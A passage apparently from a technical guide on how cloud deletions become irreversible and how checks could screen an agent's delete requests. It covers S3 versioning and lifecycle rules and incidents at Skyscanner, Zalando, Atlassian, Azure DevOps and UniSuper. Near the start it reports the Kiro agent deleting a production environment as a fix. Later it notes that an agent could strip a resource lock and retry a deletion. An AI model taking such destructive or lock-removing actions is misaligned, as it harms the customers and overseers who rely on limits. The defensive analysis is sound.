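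Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and only in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

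Amazon didn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment, so both accounts of the cause can be right. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made the deletion possible but doesn't explain why the agent considered it a reasonable fix. Neither side has named the software Kiro used to make the change, so outsiders can't tell whether a plan or change set would have shown the deletion beforehand.

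### Deletion by omission

Replacement requires someone to change a setting, but tools that make the real system match a file can also delete a resource because the file no longer mentions it. Terraform's JSON gives the reason for such a deletion as `delete_because_no_resource_config`. The tool can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a mistake.

Skyscanner, a travel search company, lost its website this way on 24 August 2021. It used Argo CD, a program that keeps Kubernetes clusters in line with configuration files and can *prune* them, deleting whatever the files no longer contain. According to iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, a training exercise based on Skyscanner's own report, an edit that was supposed to have no effect removed the double braces in a central file that mark where a template inserts its values. The resulting configuration contained no valid namespaces or services, so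 Argo CD deleted 478 services across all regions. The website and apps were down for four and a half hours, and full recovery took two more days.

Skyscanner had divided its system into separate cells so that a failure in one region wouldn't spread. But all the cells took their configuration from the same file, so the change went to all of them at once.

Argo CD's `allowEmpty: false` setting makes it refuse to prune an application whose files produce no resources. iximiuz Labs recommends this setting, but it would let through a faulty template that still produced one service out of 478. The exercise uses a better guard, which counts the services in the new output and stops if there are fewer than expected. Like `terraform plan`, this guard checks the result of the edit rather than its text, where two missing pairs of braces look trivial.

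*Tale of 'metadpata'* (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024) describes a similar incident at the fashion retailer Zalando in November 2022. A change to a test account's configuration also added a stray "p" to the field name `metadata`. A background program used that field to determine which AWS accounts should exist. Because the field was missing, the program found no such accounts and began to decommission all of them.

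The program deleted the DNS zones, which translate names such as a shop's web address into server addresses. Zalando's shop went offline, and most engineers were locked out of AWS and their internal tools, which also relied on those names. Some colleagues copied DNS entries from their machines' caches before the entries expired. The deletion process hit an error partway through, which limited the damage. Zalando had earlier sped up its deletions to save money, which left less time to notice the problem.

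A check can distinguish a missing field from an empty list before any deletion logic runs. Zalando now validates its configuration files against a schema that requires the mandatory fields, which would have caught this typo. It also posts a preview of CloudFormation change sets under each proposed change and rolls changes out to test accounts first. When an account is decommissioned, the tool now blocks its network traffic and disconnects its DNS zone, then waits a week before deleting anything, so that anyone who still depends on the account has time to complain.

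## Amazon S3: lifecycle rules, versioning and replication

Zalando had to build a one-week delay into its deletions itself. Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, can be configured to provide a similar delay. The settings belong to the bucket that holds the files, so the same delete request can be reversible or permanent depending on the bucket.

S3 is an *object store*. It keeps each file as an *object* in a *bucket*, under a name called a *key*, such as `contracts/42.pdf`. The slash is part of the key and doesn't create a folder, and `contracts/` is a *prefix* that many keys can share. S3 has no foreign keys, so deleting one object doesn't delete others. A check has to determine whether the object is really gone, and from what date.

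### One delete request, several results

Suppose the invented shop keeps its signed contracts in a bucket called `shop-files`. When Django's signal function removes customer 42's contract, S3 receives a request like this:

```
DELETE /contracts/42.pdf HTTP/1.1
Host: shop-files.s3.amazonaws.com
```

The result depends on *versioning*, a bucket setting that makes S3 keep earlier versions of each object. The setting is off by default, and without it S3 deletes the contract permanently, according to AWS's *DeleteObject* documentation.

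With versioning on, S3 keeps the contract as a *noncurrent* version instead of erasing it, and adds a *delete marker*, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version. Anyone who requests the contract gets a 404 error, as AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains, but the contract reappears if somebody deletes the marker.

A delete request can also specify a version by adding `?versionId=...` to the key. S3 permanently deletes that version, even with versioning on. But if the ID belongs to a delete marker, the request restores the deleted object. A check therefore has to look up the ID before it can rate the request.

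Removing a delete marker requires permission to delete object versions, according to AWS. An agent that can undo its own deletions this way can therefore also delete objects permanently. It is safer to let the agent restore files by copying the old version to the same key, which requires only permission to read versions and write objects.

Once versioning is on, the owner of a bucket can only *suspend* it, not turn it off. S3 then keeps the existing versions but gives each new object the version ID `null`. A delete request without a version ID removes the null version, if there is one, and adds a delete marker. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* warns that the content of the null version is lost. If the shop suspended versioning in June, such a request hides a contract uploaded in May but destroys one uploaded in July. Contracts uploaded before the shop first turned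 versioning on also have the ID `null`, so the request would destroy those too.

S3 returns the status code 204 for a successful deletion whether it hid the object behind a delete marker or permanently deleted it. The response headers can show that S3 added a marker, but only after the deletion.

### Lifecycle rules

A *lifecycle rule* makes S3 delete objects, or move them to cheaper storage, after a set time. AWS's *Lifecycle configuration elements* describes two kinds of deletion. `Expiration` applies to current versions and works much like an ordinary delete request. It permanently deletes the object if the bucket has no versioning, and adds a delete marker if it does. `NoncurrentVersionExpiration` permanently deletes versions that were already replaced or deleted.

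Each rule has a filter, which selects objects by prefix, tag, size or a combination of these. An empty filter selects the whole bucket. A prefix is only a string, so `contracts` without the final slash also matches `contracts-signed/`. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon S3 Lifecycle issues* recommends using this to select `sales1999/`, `sales2000/` and `sales2001/` with one rule, but it also makes it easy to select objects by accident.

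A lifecycle rule can filter objects by tag, so changing an object's tags can schedule its deletion. If a rule expires objects tagged `status=closed`, an agent that adds this tag to a contract schedules the contract for deletion without sending a delete request. According to AWS's *Expiring objects*, S3 checks the tag again when it carries out the deletion, so removing the tag in time cancels the deletion.

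S3 runs lifecycle rules once a day and rounds each deadline up to the next midnight UTC. It then queues the objects for deletion and may not delete them until days or even weeks later, according to AWS's *Setting an S3 Lifecycle configuration on a bucket*. As with GitLab's pipelines, an object that is still there may yet be deleted.

### From the delete request to the final loss

Suppose `shop-files` has versioning on and a single rule, which destroys noncurrent versions after 30 days:

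```json
{ "Rules": [ {
    "ID": "remove-old-versions",
    "Filter": { "Prefix": "" },
    "Status": "Enabled",
    "NoncurrentVersionExpiration": { "NoncurrentDays": 30 }
} ] }
```

The bucket holds 12,000 contracts. Customers signed new versions of 300 of them in the past month, so S3 is storing 12,300 versions. On 1 October at 10:30 UTC, an agent deletes 400 contracts without giving version IDs. One of them is contract 42, whose customer had signed a new version on 20 September at 15:00.

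| Time (UTC) | Event | The 400 deleted contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October, 10:30 | S3 adds 400 delete markers | Hidden but recoverable |
| 21 October, 00:00 | The September version of contract 42 that the customer replaced reaches its deadline | Latest versions still recoverable |
| 31 October, 10:30 | 30 days have passed since the deletion | Still recoverable |
| 1 November, 00:00 | The rounded deadline arrives, and S3 may now destroy the 400 versions | Recoverable only by luck |
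| Up to several weeks later | S3 destroys them | Gone |

Right after the request, an ordinary listing shows 11,600 contracts, but the bucket now contains 12,300 versions and 400 delete markers, more entries than before. The deletion does not extend how long S3 keeps the replaced version of contract 42, because S3 counts from when its successor was created.

A check should give the deadline as 1 November at 00:00, since nobody can rely on the delay after that. It has to calculate the date itself because `HeadObject`, the call for reading an object's metadata, returns an expiry date and the responsible rule only for current versions, according to AWS's *Why isn't the lifecycle rule on my Amazon S3 bucket working*.

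If the rule also set `NewerNoncurrentVersions` to 1, S3 would always keep the most recent noncurrent version of each object, and the 400 contracts would have no deadline.

Restoring files close to the deadline has its own risk. AWS warns that if someone permanently deletes a current version to restore the previous one, the lifecycle process may not register the change in time and may permanently delete the version they wanted. A delete marker is also a current version, so on 31 October the shop should copy the old contracts instead of deleting the markers.

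### A call that deletes nothing at first

A request that writes a lifecycle rule can destroy far more than any single delete request. Suppose the shop has another bucket, without versioning, that holds 6 million objects: 4 million log files and 2 million invoices and reports. Somebody asks an agent to remove logs older than 90 days, and it sends this configuration with `PutBucketLifecycleConfiguration`:

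```json
{ "Rules": [ {
    "ID": "delete-old-logs",
    "Filter": { "Prefix": "" },
    "Status": "Enabled",
    "Expiration": { "Days": 90 }
} ] }
```

The prefix should have been `logs/`. When S3 returns a success code, all 6 million objects are still there. Within minutes the rule takes effect, and S3 starts to queue every object more than 90 days old, including the invoices. If 5.7 million objects are that old, the call will delete them all, and each day afterwards S3 will delete any others that pass the limit.

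The call also overwrites the bucket's existing configuration, which can contain up to 1,000 rules, according to AWS's *PutBucketLifecycleConfiguration*. The new configuration doesn't show this effect. If the bucket had 12 rules, it now has one. The lost rules might have moved invoices to cheaper storage or deleted personal data after a legal time limit. Nothing fails when they disappear, so the shop may keep data for years that it was supposed to delete.

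A rule can also specify a date instead of a number of days. If the date is in the past, every matching object becomes eligible for expiration immediately, and S3 keeps expiring new matching objects until somebody disables the rule. AWS's web console can't create date-based rules, but the API can, so an agent is more likely to write one than a person using the console.

Denying an agent permission to delete objects doesn't stop lifecycle rules from deleting them. S3 carries out lifecycle deletions through internal endpoints, not the `DeleteObject` call, and they continue even if the bucket's access policy denies every action to everyone. AWS therefore advises owners who want to block deletion to deny permissions for deleting objects, deleting versions, and writing the lifecycle configuration. MITRE's *Data Destruction*, part of a catalog of attack techniques, lists lifecycle changes as a way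 to destroy a whole bucket.

A check can handle such a call much like a Terraform plan. It reads the current rules with `GetBucketLifecycleConfiguration`, compares them with the new ones, and reports every rule the call would remove. It then lists the bucket and counts the objects that match each new filter. Listing 6 million objects takes a while, but the empty prefix alone is a good reason to stop the call.

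A lifecycle deletion can be cancelled while it is pending, unlike the deletion of Datadog's namespace. Disabling the rule removes the waiting objects from S3's queue. S3 can't restore objects it has already deleted, and turning on versioning helps only objects that weren't yet eligible for deletion. A default setting can also schedule a deletion. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the pension fund UniSuper's private cloud at the end of a default term.

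### Missing images on Discourse forums

Discourse, an open-source forum program, can store users' images in S3. When it removes an upload, it moves the file to a `tombstone` folder, where the file is supposed to stay for a grace period. The error log in *Amazon S3 job exception*, a thread on Discourse's support forum, shows that a scheduled job in Discourse writes the lifecycle rule for this folder.

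In 2018, owners of Discourse forums reported that images were vanishing from posts that nobody had deleted. One owner reported about 60 missing images in *S3 上的图片正在消失!* ("Images on S3 are disappearing!"). Discourse's recovery tool couldn't restore them because they were no longer in the tombstone, which holds deleted files for a grace period, and the owner was told to use a backup. A developer had just found a bug that could delete files in the tombstone immediately instead of after that period.

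Another owner suspected the lifecycle rule because the missing images were all in the tombstone folder. But lifecycle rules can't move an object to a different key, so something else must have put them there, most likely Discourse. It's unclear from the thread whether the rule then destroyed the first owner's images. Anyone who had read the rule beforehand would have found nothing wrong with it, because it was safe as long as the folder held only files that nobody needed, and that depended on Discourse's code.

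### Which deletions reach a replica

S3 can copy new objects automatically to another bucket, possibly in a different region or account. This is called *replication*, and it treats deletions differently from uploads. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* gives these rules:

| Deletion in the source bucket | Does S3 repeat it in the destination? |
|---|---|
| Without a version ID, if the replication rule has a `Filter` element | Only if the rule turns on replication of delete markers |
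| Without a version ID, under the older rule format with no `Filter` | Yes |
| With a version ID | No |
| By a lifecycle rule | No |

AWS added the option in the first row in November 2020, according to *Amazon S3 Replication adds support for replicating delete markers* (2020), and it isn't available for rules that select objects by tag. If a configuration uses the older format, a program that doesn't find the setting would be wrong to assume that markers stay in the source bucket.

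If S3 doesn't copy the delete markers, the 400 contracts remain visible in the replica and the shop can copy them back. Even a permanent deletion in the source doesn't delete the data in the replica, which AWS describes as protection against malicious deletions. In this respect, a replica is a better backup than Railway's volume backups were.

But by default, replication covers only objects created after somebody turned it on, so older contracts may have no replica. It also copies mistakes. If an agent overwrites a contract with an empty file, the empty file becomes the current version in both buckets.

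The destination bucket has its own lifecycle rules because S3 doesn't copy the source's. Suppose the shop replicates delete markers and, to save money, sets the destination to destroy noncurrent versions after 7 days. The replicas of the 400 contracts would reach their deadline on 9 October at 00:00, more than three weeks before the originals.

S3 takes no lifecycle action on an object whose replication is pending or has failed, so a replication fault can delay deletions. Repairing replication could then let the delayed deletions proceed, much as the recovery of `metrics-server` did at Datadog.

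### Retention locks

*Object Lock* prevents anyone from permanently deleting a version before a set date. In *governance* mode, a user with a special permission can override the lock by adding a header to the delete request. In *compliance* mode, not even the account's root user can override it. A *legal hold* protects a version until somebody removes the hold.

The lock protects versions, so an ordinary delete request still succeeds and hides the object behind a delete marker. The shop's website would lose access to the contracts, but S3 wouldn't destroy them on 1 November, because lifecycle rules don't delete locked noncurrent versions. Replicas receive the same retention dates as the originals.

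A lock is the only one of these protections that guarantees data will be kept for a set period, but it also applies to data stored by mistake. If an agent uploads the wrong customer's data to a bucket in compliance mode, nobody can remove it before the retention period ends. *MFA Delete* is less rigid. It requires a code from an authentication device each time a version is permanently deleted, and an agent normally can't supply that code by itself.

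### Soft delete at Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud Storage and Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage also have versioning, and both offer soft delete as a separate setting. Since 2024, Google has turned soft delete on by default for new buckets, with a retention period of seven days that owners can extend to 90 days or turn off. Azure allows a period from one day to a year. It sets seven days by default for storage accounts created in the web portal, which agents usually don't use to set up storage. For accounts created from the command line or a template, soft delete is off by default.

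Deleted objects can't be recovered from a default S3 bucket. A default Google Cloud Storage bucket keeps them recoverable for a week, and in Azure recovery depends on how the storage account was created. Owners can change these settings, so a check should read the current setting rather than assume the default.

Google and Microsoft apply a changed retention period only to data deleted after the change, but S3 also applies a new lifecycle rule to versions already waiting to be permanently deleted. If somebody shortened the shop's rule from 30 days to 5 on 15 October, the 400 contracts would become eligible for permanent deletion almost at once.

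### Classifying a deletion in S3

Before a delete request runs, a check with read access can collect most of what it needs:

| Call | What the check learns |
|---|---|
| `GetBucketVersioning` | Whether versioning is on, suspended or was never on |
| `ListObjectVersions` | The ID of each version, and which entries are delete markers |
| `GetBucketLifecycleConfiguration` | When S3 will destroy noncurrent versions |
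| `GetObjectRetention`, `GetObjectLegalHold` | Whether a lock protects the version |
| `GetBucketReplication` | Where replicas go, and whether markers follow |
| `GetBucketNotificationConfiguration` | Whether S3 reports deletions to another program |

A delete request without a version ID is *final* if versioning was never on, or if it is suspended and the current version's ID is `null`. Otherwise the deletion is *hidden*, or *recoverable for N days* if a lifecycle rule for noncurrent versions matches the object, where N comes from the shortest matching rule. A delete request with a version ID is final unless a lock blocks it or the ID belongs to a delete marker.

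The check can also add an `If-Match` header to the delete request, so that S3 refuses to delete the object if its content has changed since the check. Another header names the bucket's expected owner, and S3 rejects the request if the bucket belongs to a different account. S3 has no such condition for the bucket's settings, which somebody could change between the check and the deletion.

The notification setting can make S3 start a program whenever somebody deletes an object. The configuration shows which program runs but not what it does, so this is a smaller version of the problem with triggers.

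If the replica is in another company's account, the check probably can't read the rules there and should report the replica's lifetime as unknown. "Recoverable for 30 days" is also only a forecast, because anyone with the right permission can rewrite the rules in that time. On a Discourse forum, a scheduled job rewrites them.

S3 also has no record of who uses an object. The links on the shop's website will break as soon as the contracts are deleted, even while the files are still recoverable. If the agent deleted the customers through Django, the database rows that linked each contract to its customer are gone too, so the shop could restore all 400 files on 20 October and still not know which customer signed which contract.

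## Atlassian 2022 and Azure DevOps 2023: deleting the container in place of its contents

The faulty S3 lifecycle rule deleted too much because its filter was too broad. A request to delete a single object can also delete too much if it names the object's container instead, such as a customer's whole account rather than one program installed in it. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the online workspace Confluence, deleted 883 sites this way in April 2022. A team at Microsoft made a similar mistake in May 2023 and lost 17 production databases. Ordinary scripts, not AI agents, sent the requests in both cases.

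### Atlassian: site IDs instead of app IDs

An Atlassian *site* is a container for all the products a customer uses at one web address. Some sites had an add-on called Insight, which Atlassian had acquired and built into one of its own products in 2021. This made the standalone app redundant, so Atlassian's engineers set out to delete it with an existing script.

According to Atlassian's post-incident review (2022), the team that requested the deletion sent the IDs of the sites instead of the IDs of the app installations. The API accepted both kinds and deleted whichever app or site the ID identified, without warning which of the two it was about to delete.

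Atlassian had several safeguards, but none of them covered the IDs in the final list:

| Safeguard | What it covered | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Which API endpoint the script called, and how | Nobody checked what the IDs referred to |
| Test in the staging environment | The script | The IDs didn't exist in staging |
| First production run, on 30 sites | The script with real app IDs | Atlassian had collected those IDs before the misunderstanding |
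| Monitoring | Unexpected faults | The sites disappeared through a standard workflow |

The run on 30 sites deleted the app without side effects, but it didn't test the new list. A trial on the first few entries of that list would have deleted a few sites and probably exposed the mistake.

The second run started at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and deleted the sites one after another until 08:01. The first customer complaint arrived at 07:46. At a steady pace, the script would have deleted about 300 sites by then, with almost 600 left. Atlassian didn't start its major incident process until 08:17, and it confirmed the link to the script at 08:53.

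### Why restoring the sites took two weeks

The deletion affected 775 customers, some of whom had no access for up to 14 days. Atlassian kept backups for 30 days and could restore a single site, but it had no process for restoring hundreds at once. Its databases also held data from many customers, so restoring a whole database to its 5 April state would have erased newer work by customers whose sites were still running. Engineers had to extract each deleted site's data separately.

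A site's data was spread across many services, including those for user accounts, permissions, attachments and third-party apps. Atlassian first created a new site, with a new ID, for each deleted one. Many systems had stored the old ID, so the engineers had to update those records and coordinate with the vendors of third-party apps. CERN's engineers had a smaller version of this problem when their storage volumes still held the IDs of deleted claims.

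At that rate, the work would have taken three weeks. On 9 April, the engineers proposed re-creating the deleted records with their original IDs instead, which removed more than half of the steps:

| | New site with new IDs | Old IDs reused |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 70, mostly in sequence | Over 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours per batch | About 12 hours per site |
| Period of use | 5 to 14 April | 14 to 17 April |
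| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |

The script had also deleted the names of the sites' administrators, so Atlassian lacked a reliable list of people to contact. Most affected customers couldn't use the online support form because it required a valid site address.

Atlassian restored most customers' main databases to a point five minutes before the deletion. For 57 customers, it first restored some databases to an earlier point and had to recover the remaining data later. Atlassian puts the final loss at no more than five minutes of data. A check that covered only whether the data was recoverable would have rated this deletion as fairly harmless, although some customers went two weeks without the tools they used for work. An estimate of reach should therefore include recovery time, if anyone has measured it for that number of objects.

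### Azure DevOps: a server instead of a database

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's suite of services for storing, building and releasing software. Its engineers sometimes take snapshots of production databases to investigate a customer's problem or test an improvement, and a daily job deletes old snapshots. Each snapshot was a database on the same *Azure SQL server* as the production databases. An Azure SQL server is a container for databases.

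In Microsoft's post-mortem, engineering manager Eric Mattingly traces the outage to a software upgrade. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo* quotes the post-mortem at length. Engineers were replacing an outdated library for managing Azure with a newer one. This required changing many API calls, which they did in one large pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review). In the snapshot job, someone mistakenly replaced the call that deletes a database with one that deletes its server.

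In the new library, the two calls can look almost the same. This illustration isn't Microsoft's actual code:

```csharp
await database.DeleteAsync(WaitUntil.Completed);
await server.DeleteAsync(WaitUntil.Completed);
```

Both lines are valid, so a compiler wouldn't report an error. A reviewer would have to notice one wrong word among many routine replacements. Steve Jones, a database editor, argues in *Large PRs are Bad* (Voice of the DBA, 2023) that people review longer changes less carefully. That is plausible here, though he offers it as experience rather than evidence.

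Microsoft ran the new version internally first, in an environment it calls Ring 0. The fault caused no problem there because the job had no old snapshot to delete. According to Correia (2023), in *Infrastructure as Code*, Ring 0 had no snapshots at all. In South Brazil, the job found a snapshot that was old enough and deleted the server, along with all 17 production databases of that *scale unit*, a group of servers and databases that handles a share of the customers. (Correia describes several deleted servers, but Mattingly mentions only one.)

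The outage lasted from 12:10 to 22:31 UTC on 24 May. Microsoft detected it within 20 minutes but didn't identify the root cause until 16:04, according to TechRadar's *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo*. No data was lost, but several things slowed the recovery:

- Azure's customers can't restore a deleted SQL server themselves. The Azure DevOps team was in the same position and had to call in the Azure SQL team, which took about an hour, according to WinBuzzer's *Major Microsoft Azure Outage in Brazil Caused by Typo* (2023).
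- The databases had different backup settings. Some were older than the newest backup option, so Microsoft had to copy data to a paired region, which added several hours.
- The web servers kept restarting, and each restart included a warm-up task of about 90 minutes. Whenever one or two servers were ready, customer traffic overloaded them and the cycle began again. Microsoft finally blocked all traffic until every server was ready.

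The last problem came from how the web servers reacted to the loss, so anyone who predicted the effects from a list of databases would have missed it.

### Similar requests at different levels

Cloud systems arrange objects in a hierarchy, in which a customer's account contains groups, a group contains servers and a server contains databases. Requests to delete objects at different levels often look alike. Atlassian used the correct delete call but passed it an object one level too high, while Azure DevOps used a call that deletes objects at the wrong level.

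Some identifiers make the level visible. Ansible's *azure.azcollection.azure_rm_lock module*, a reference page for an automation tool, gives Azure's formats, in which each ID is a path through the hierarchy. If the invented shop used Azure, these could be the IDs of a snapshot database, its server and the resource group around them:

```
/subscriptions/81c.../resourceGroups/shop/providers/Microsoft.Sql
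    /servers/main/databases/snapshot-0412

/subscriptions/81c.../resourceGroups/shop/providers/Microsoft.Sql
    /servers/main

/subscriptions/81c.../resourceGroups/shop
```

A program can read the level from an Azure path without querying Azure, while it has to look up the level of an opaque ID like Railway's. But removing the end of a path leaves a valid ID for a larger container, so an agent that assembles an ID from pieces and drops the last two would get the server instead of an error.

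### Look up the object, list its contents, compare with the task

A check for this kind of mistake needs the request and a description of what the task is supposed to delete:

```python
def check_delete(target_id, task):
    target = look_up(target_id)
    if target is None:
        return "unknown"
    if target.type != task.expected_type:
        return "refuse"
    for child in list_contents(target):
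        if child.type not in task.expected_contents:
            return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

The function finds the object's type, then lists everything inside it at every level. It blocks the deletion if the type is wrong or the object contains something the task doesn't mention. If it can't get the complete list, it should return "unknown".

| | Atlassian | Azure DevOps |
|---|---|---|
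| Task | Delete the standalone Insight app | Delete old snapshot databases |
| Expected type | App | Database |
| Type of the actual target | Site | Server |
| Contents | The customer's products, users and settings | 17 production databases and at least one snapshot |
| Result | Refuse | Refuse |

In both cases, the object's type alone was enough to reveal the mistake. Looking up the type changes nothing, so the check could have run safely in production with the real IDs. It would also have shown that Atlassian's staging test didn't cover the deletion, because the IDs didn't exist in staging and every lookup there would have returned "unknown".

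The expected type has to come from the task, not from the call. A check that only compared the Azure call with its target would have approved it, because the call was for deleting a server and the target was a server. The request conflicted only with the purpose of the job, which was to remove old snapshots. Separate endpoints for each type have the same limitation. They would have stopped Atlassian's script, because a site ID sent to the app endpoint would have caused an error, but Azure already had separate calls and the engineers used the wrong one.

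An agent's instructions are usually in ordinary language, so something has to translate "remove the old snapshots" into an expected type. If the agent does this just before the call, it may repeat its mistake and declare a server as the expected type. It is safer to record the type when the task begins, or to have a separate program or person derive it from the user's instructions.

Comparing types also can't catch a mix-up between two objects of the same type. The Railway customer who confused two volumes on 13 April would have passed this check, since both were volumes. The snapshot job therefore needs another condition, such as a name or tag that only snapshots have.

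### When listing the contents is hard

Azure can list the databases on a server with one request. At Atlassian, a site's contents were spread across many services, so a complete list would have required querying each one. The engineers restoring the sites kept running into dependencies they hadn't foreseen, so it seems unlikely that anyone had such a list beforehand. A partial list showing that an ID belonged to a site with Jira and Confluence would still have been enough to stop the script, though not to estimate how long restoration would take.

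A complete list of what a call will delete won't prevent a mistaken deletion unless a person or program compares it with the deletion's purpose. Atlassian's reviewers knew the purpose and could see the script, but their review process didn't include looking up the IDs. The Azure job ran automatically every day. If it had logged "deleting server with 17 production databases" and continued, somebody might have found the cause sooner, but the databases would still have been deleted. An unattended job needs a program that makes the comparison and can refuse the request.

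A large batch also needs a summary, because a person shown 883 separate lookups will probably stop reading. A line such as "expected 883 apps, found 883 sites" is hard to misunderstand.

### Permissions and locks on containers

A narrower permission would have stopped the snapshot job from deleting the server, without any lookup. Azure has separate permissions for deleting a database and deleting a server. The job needed only the first, but it must have had both, because the server deletion succeeded.

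Microsoft fixed the bug and added a test that deletes snapshot databases on real Azure resources. It also began to put *resource locks* on important resources, according to WinBuzzer. Kroeze (2025) describes the two main types. `CanNotDelete` blocks deletion, while `ReadOnly` also blocks changes. An administrator can lock a single resource, a resource group or a whole subscription, the container for a customer's resources in Azure. (Deleting a subscription has rules of its own.)

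Microsoft explains that locks are separate from Azure's ordinary permissions, so a lock stops even a program with full administrator rights. If the server in South Brazil had been locked, the faulty job would have received an error.

A lock on a container also applies to its contents. If Microsoft locked a server that held both production databases and snapshots, the daily job could no longer delete the snapshots. This may be one reason Microsoft now puts snapshot databases on separate servers. The separation also helps without a lock, because a job that deletes the wrong server then destroys only snapshots.

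Azure resource locks apply to management requests, such as deleting a server, but not to normal use of the resource, according to Groenewegen's *Lock Azure resources to prevent accidental deletion*. An agent with an SQL connection could still delete every row in a locked database. SharePoint Europe's *Decoding Azure Locks* notes that automated systems that apply locks usually have permission to remove them too. An agent running with the same identity could hit the error, remove the lock and retry the deletion, so a check has to cover lock removals, just as it has to cover changes to RDS deletion protection.

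Locks can also interfere with routine work. Microsoft warns that a `CanNotDelete` lock on a resource group prevents Azure from clearing old entries from the group's deployment history. Once the history reaches 800 entries, new deployments fail. Such a lock can also make backups fail. Locking only the database server avoids the deployment history problem.

Atlassian has to delete sites when customers leave, so it couldn't lock every site. It immediately blocked bulk deletions, then planned to use soft delete for all customer data and to allow deletion only after a site had been deactivated. Under that last rule, the API would have rejected the IDs of active sites even if the script, its reviewers and the team that supplied the list had all made the same mistake. Atlassian also planned to try each new kind of deletion on its own sites first. The list of 883 had included some of those, but the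 script had treated them the same as customers' sites.

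## UniSuper, May 2024: what goes when a cloud account, project or user is deleted

In 2024, Google Cloud's own software deleted much of the computer system of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google's operators had left a field blank about a year earlier. Nobody had sent a delete request, whereas Atlassian's script and Microsoft's snapshot job each sent one that a check could have stopped.

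### A blank field with a default of one year

UniSuper rented several *private clouds* from Google Cloud VMware Engine, which runs each customer's virtual machines on dedicated hardware. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google operators created one of these private clouds with an internal tool in early 2023 because UniSuper had special capacity requirements. The operators followed internal procedures but left one parameter blank. The system defaulted to a fixed one-year term, a behavior Google says was unknown at the time, and deleted the private cloud when the term ended.

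UniSuper received no warning of the deletion and had no other way of knowing about it in advance. Google notifies customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one.

UniSuper members reportedly lost access on the evening of 1 May, according to FST's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage*. UniSuper reported in its *Outage update* (2024) that members could log in again at midday on 9 May and that all member services were back by 15 May. The fund kept paying pensions and managing investments throughout. It had more than 647,000 members at the end of March, though IBTimes Australia's *UniSuper Restores Services, Assures No Data Loss* gives 620,000.

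Some early descriptions overstated the damage. IBTimes Australia wrote that UniSuper's cloud account was gone, but Google deleted only one of the fund's private clouds and left its account, projects and other services intact. UniSuper and Google said in a joint statement on 8 May that the deletion had affected "both of these geographies" (UniSuper, 2024), which Google later described as two zones of a single region. Two zones protect against a failure in one data center, but not against a command that acts on both copies as one object.

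The accounts of the backups also differ. The joint statement credits backups with another provider, while Google credits backups in Google Cloud Storage in the same region and third-party backup software. UniSuper may well have used both. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) claims that without the outside backup the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google, which doesn't fit Google's list of what survived. UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) reports that the fund lost no member data and calls its multi-cloud backups crucial.

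### What there was to check

No request triggered the deletion on the day it happened, so a pre-execution check would have had nothing to inspect. The last relevant request was the one that created the private cloud, and it contained an empty field. Predicting the deletion from that request would have required knowing how the system handled the empty field, which apparently nobody at Google knew.

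Reading the new object back would have been more useful. A program could compare every setting of the finished private cloud with the customer's order, including the settings the caller left out. An end date should stand out on a system meant to run indefinitely, although Google doesn't say whether UniSuper could see the date. The same check would be useful when an agent creates a resource without most of the optional arguments.

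A regular search for pending deletions would also have worked, because it doesn't depend on anyone sending a request. After the incident, Google searched its database for them and manually reviewed all other private clouds. It also retired the internal tool and changed the behavior that scheduled the deletion.

Customers can't check every decision a provider makes about their account. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that on 20 May 2026 Google took Railway offline by blocking its Google Cloud account, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion.

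### Google Cloud projects

Most deletions of large containers do start with a request. Google Cloud groups resources into *projects*, and this is the entire request for deleting one:

```
DELETE https://cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/v3/projects/my-project-123
```

A deleted project becomes unusable immediately. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, it stays in the state `DELETE_REQUESTED` for 30 days, during which its owner can restore it. But Cloud Storage may delete the project's files after seven days, and Pub/Sub, a messaging service, may also delete data early. A check that reports the whole project as recoverable for 30 days could therefore be wrong about its files.

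In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, Arine describes deleting a project that seemed unused, then finding two weeks later that its bucket had been supplying pictures to a website. Restoring the project brought back some resources but not the bucket.

Restoring a project doesn't reconnect its billing account, and some services take up to 36 hours to work again. A customer reported in *Cloud Run europe-west1 deployments failing with "Project has been deleted"* (2026) that a restored project still couldn't release new versions of its programs in one region after more than 24 hours. The versions already running kept serving users, so a simple test of the website would have missed the problem.

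An owner can place a *lien* on a project, which blocks deletion until someone removes it. Google adds a lien itself when a project contains certain Oracle database resources, according to Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources*. Google can also warn someone who tries to delete a recently active project.

Closing a billing account can have similar effects, even if nobody asks to delete a project. According to a reply to Odunsi in *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, closing the account stops all paid services in every linked project, and Google may delete some resources while they are stopped. A check should therefore list the projects linked to a billing account before an agent closes it.

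### Azure resource groups and subscriptions

Azure offers no recovery period for a deleted *resource group*, a container for related resources. According to Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion*, Azure deletes nested resources first, then resources that manage others, then the rest, with a separate delete operation for each. If one operation fails, other resources may already be gone.

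Azure requires the caller to have permission to delete the group, but not the resources inside it. The group permission even overrides a role that excludes deleting those resources. An agent that can't delete the shop's database may therefore be able to delete the group that contains it. A permissions check has to cover whatever contains a resource as well as the resource itself.

Some resources inside the group may be recoverable through their own soft delete. The caller must remove any locks and backup data before Azure will delete the group. According to Microsoft's *Secure by default*, a backup vault that holds soft-deleted items stays recoverable for 14 days by default.

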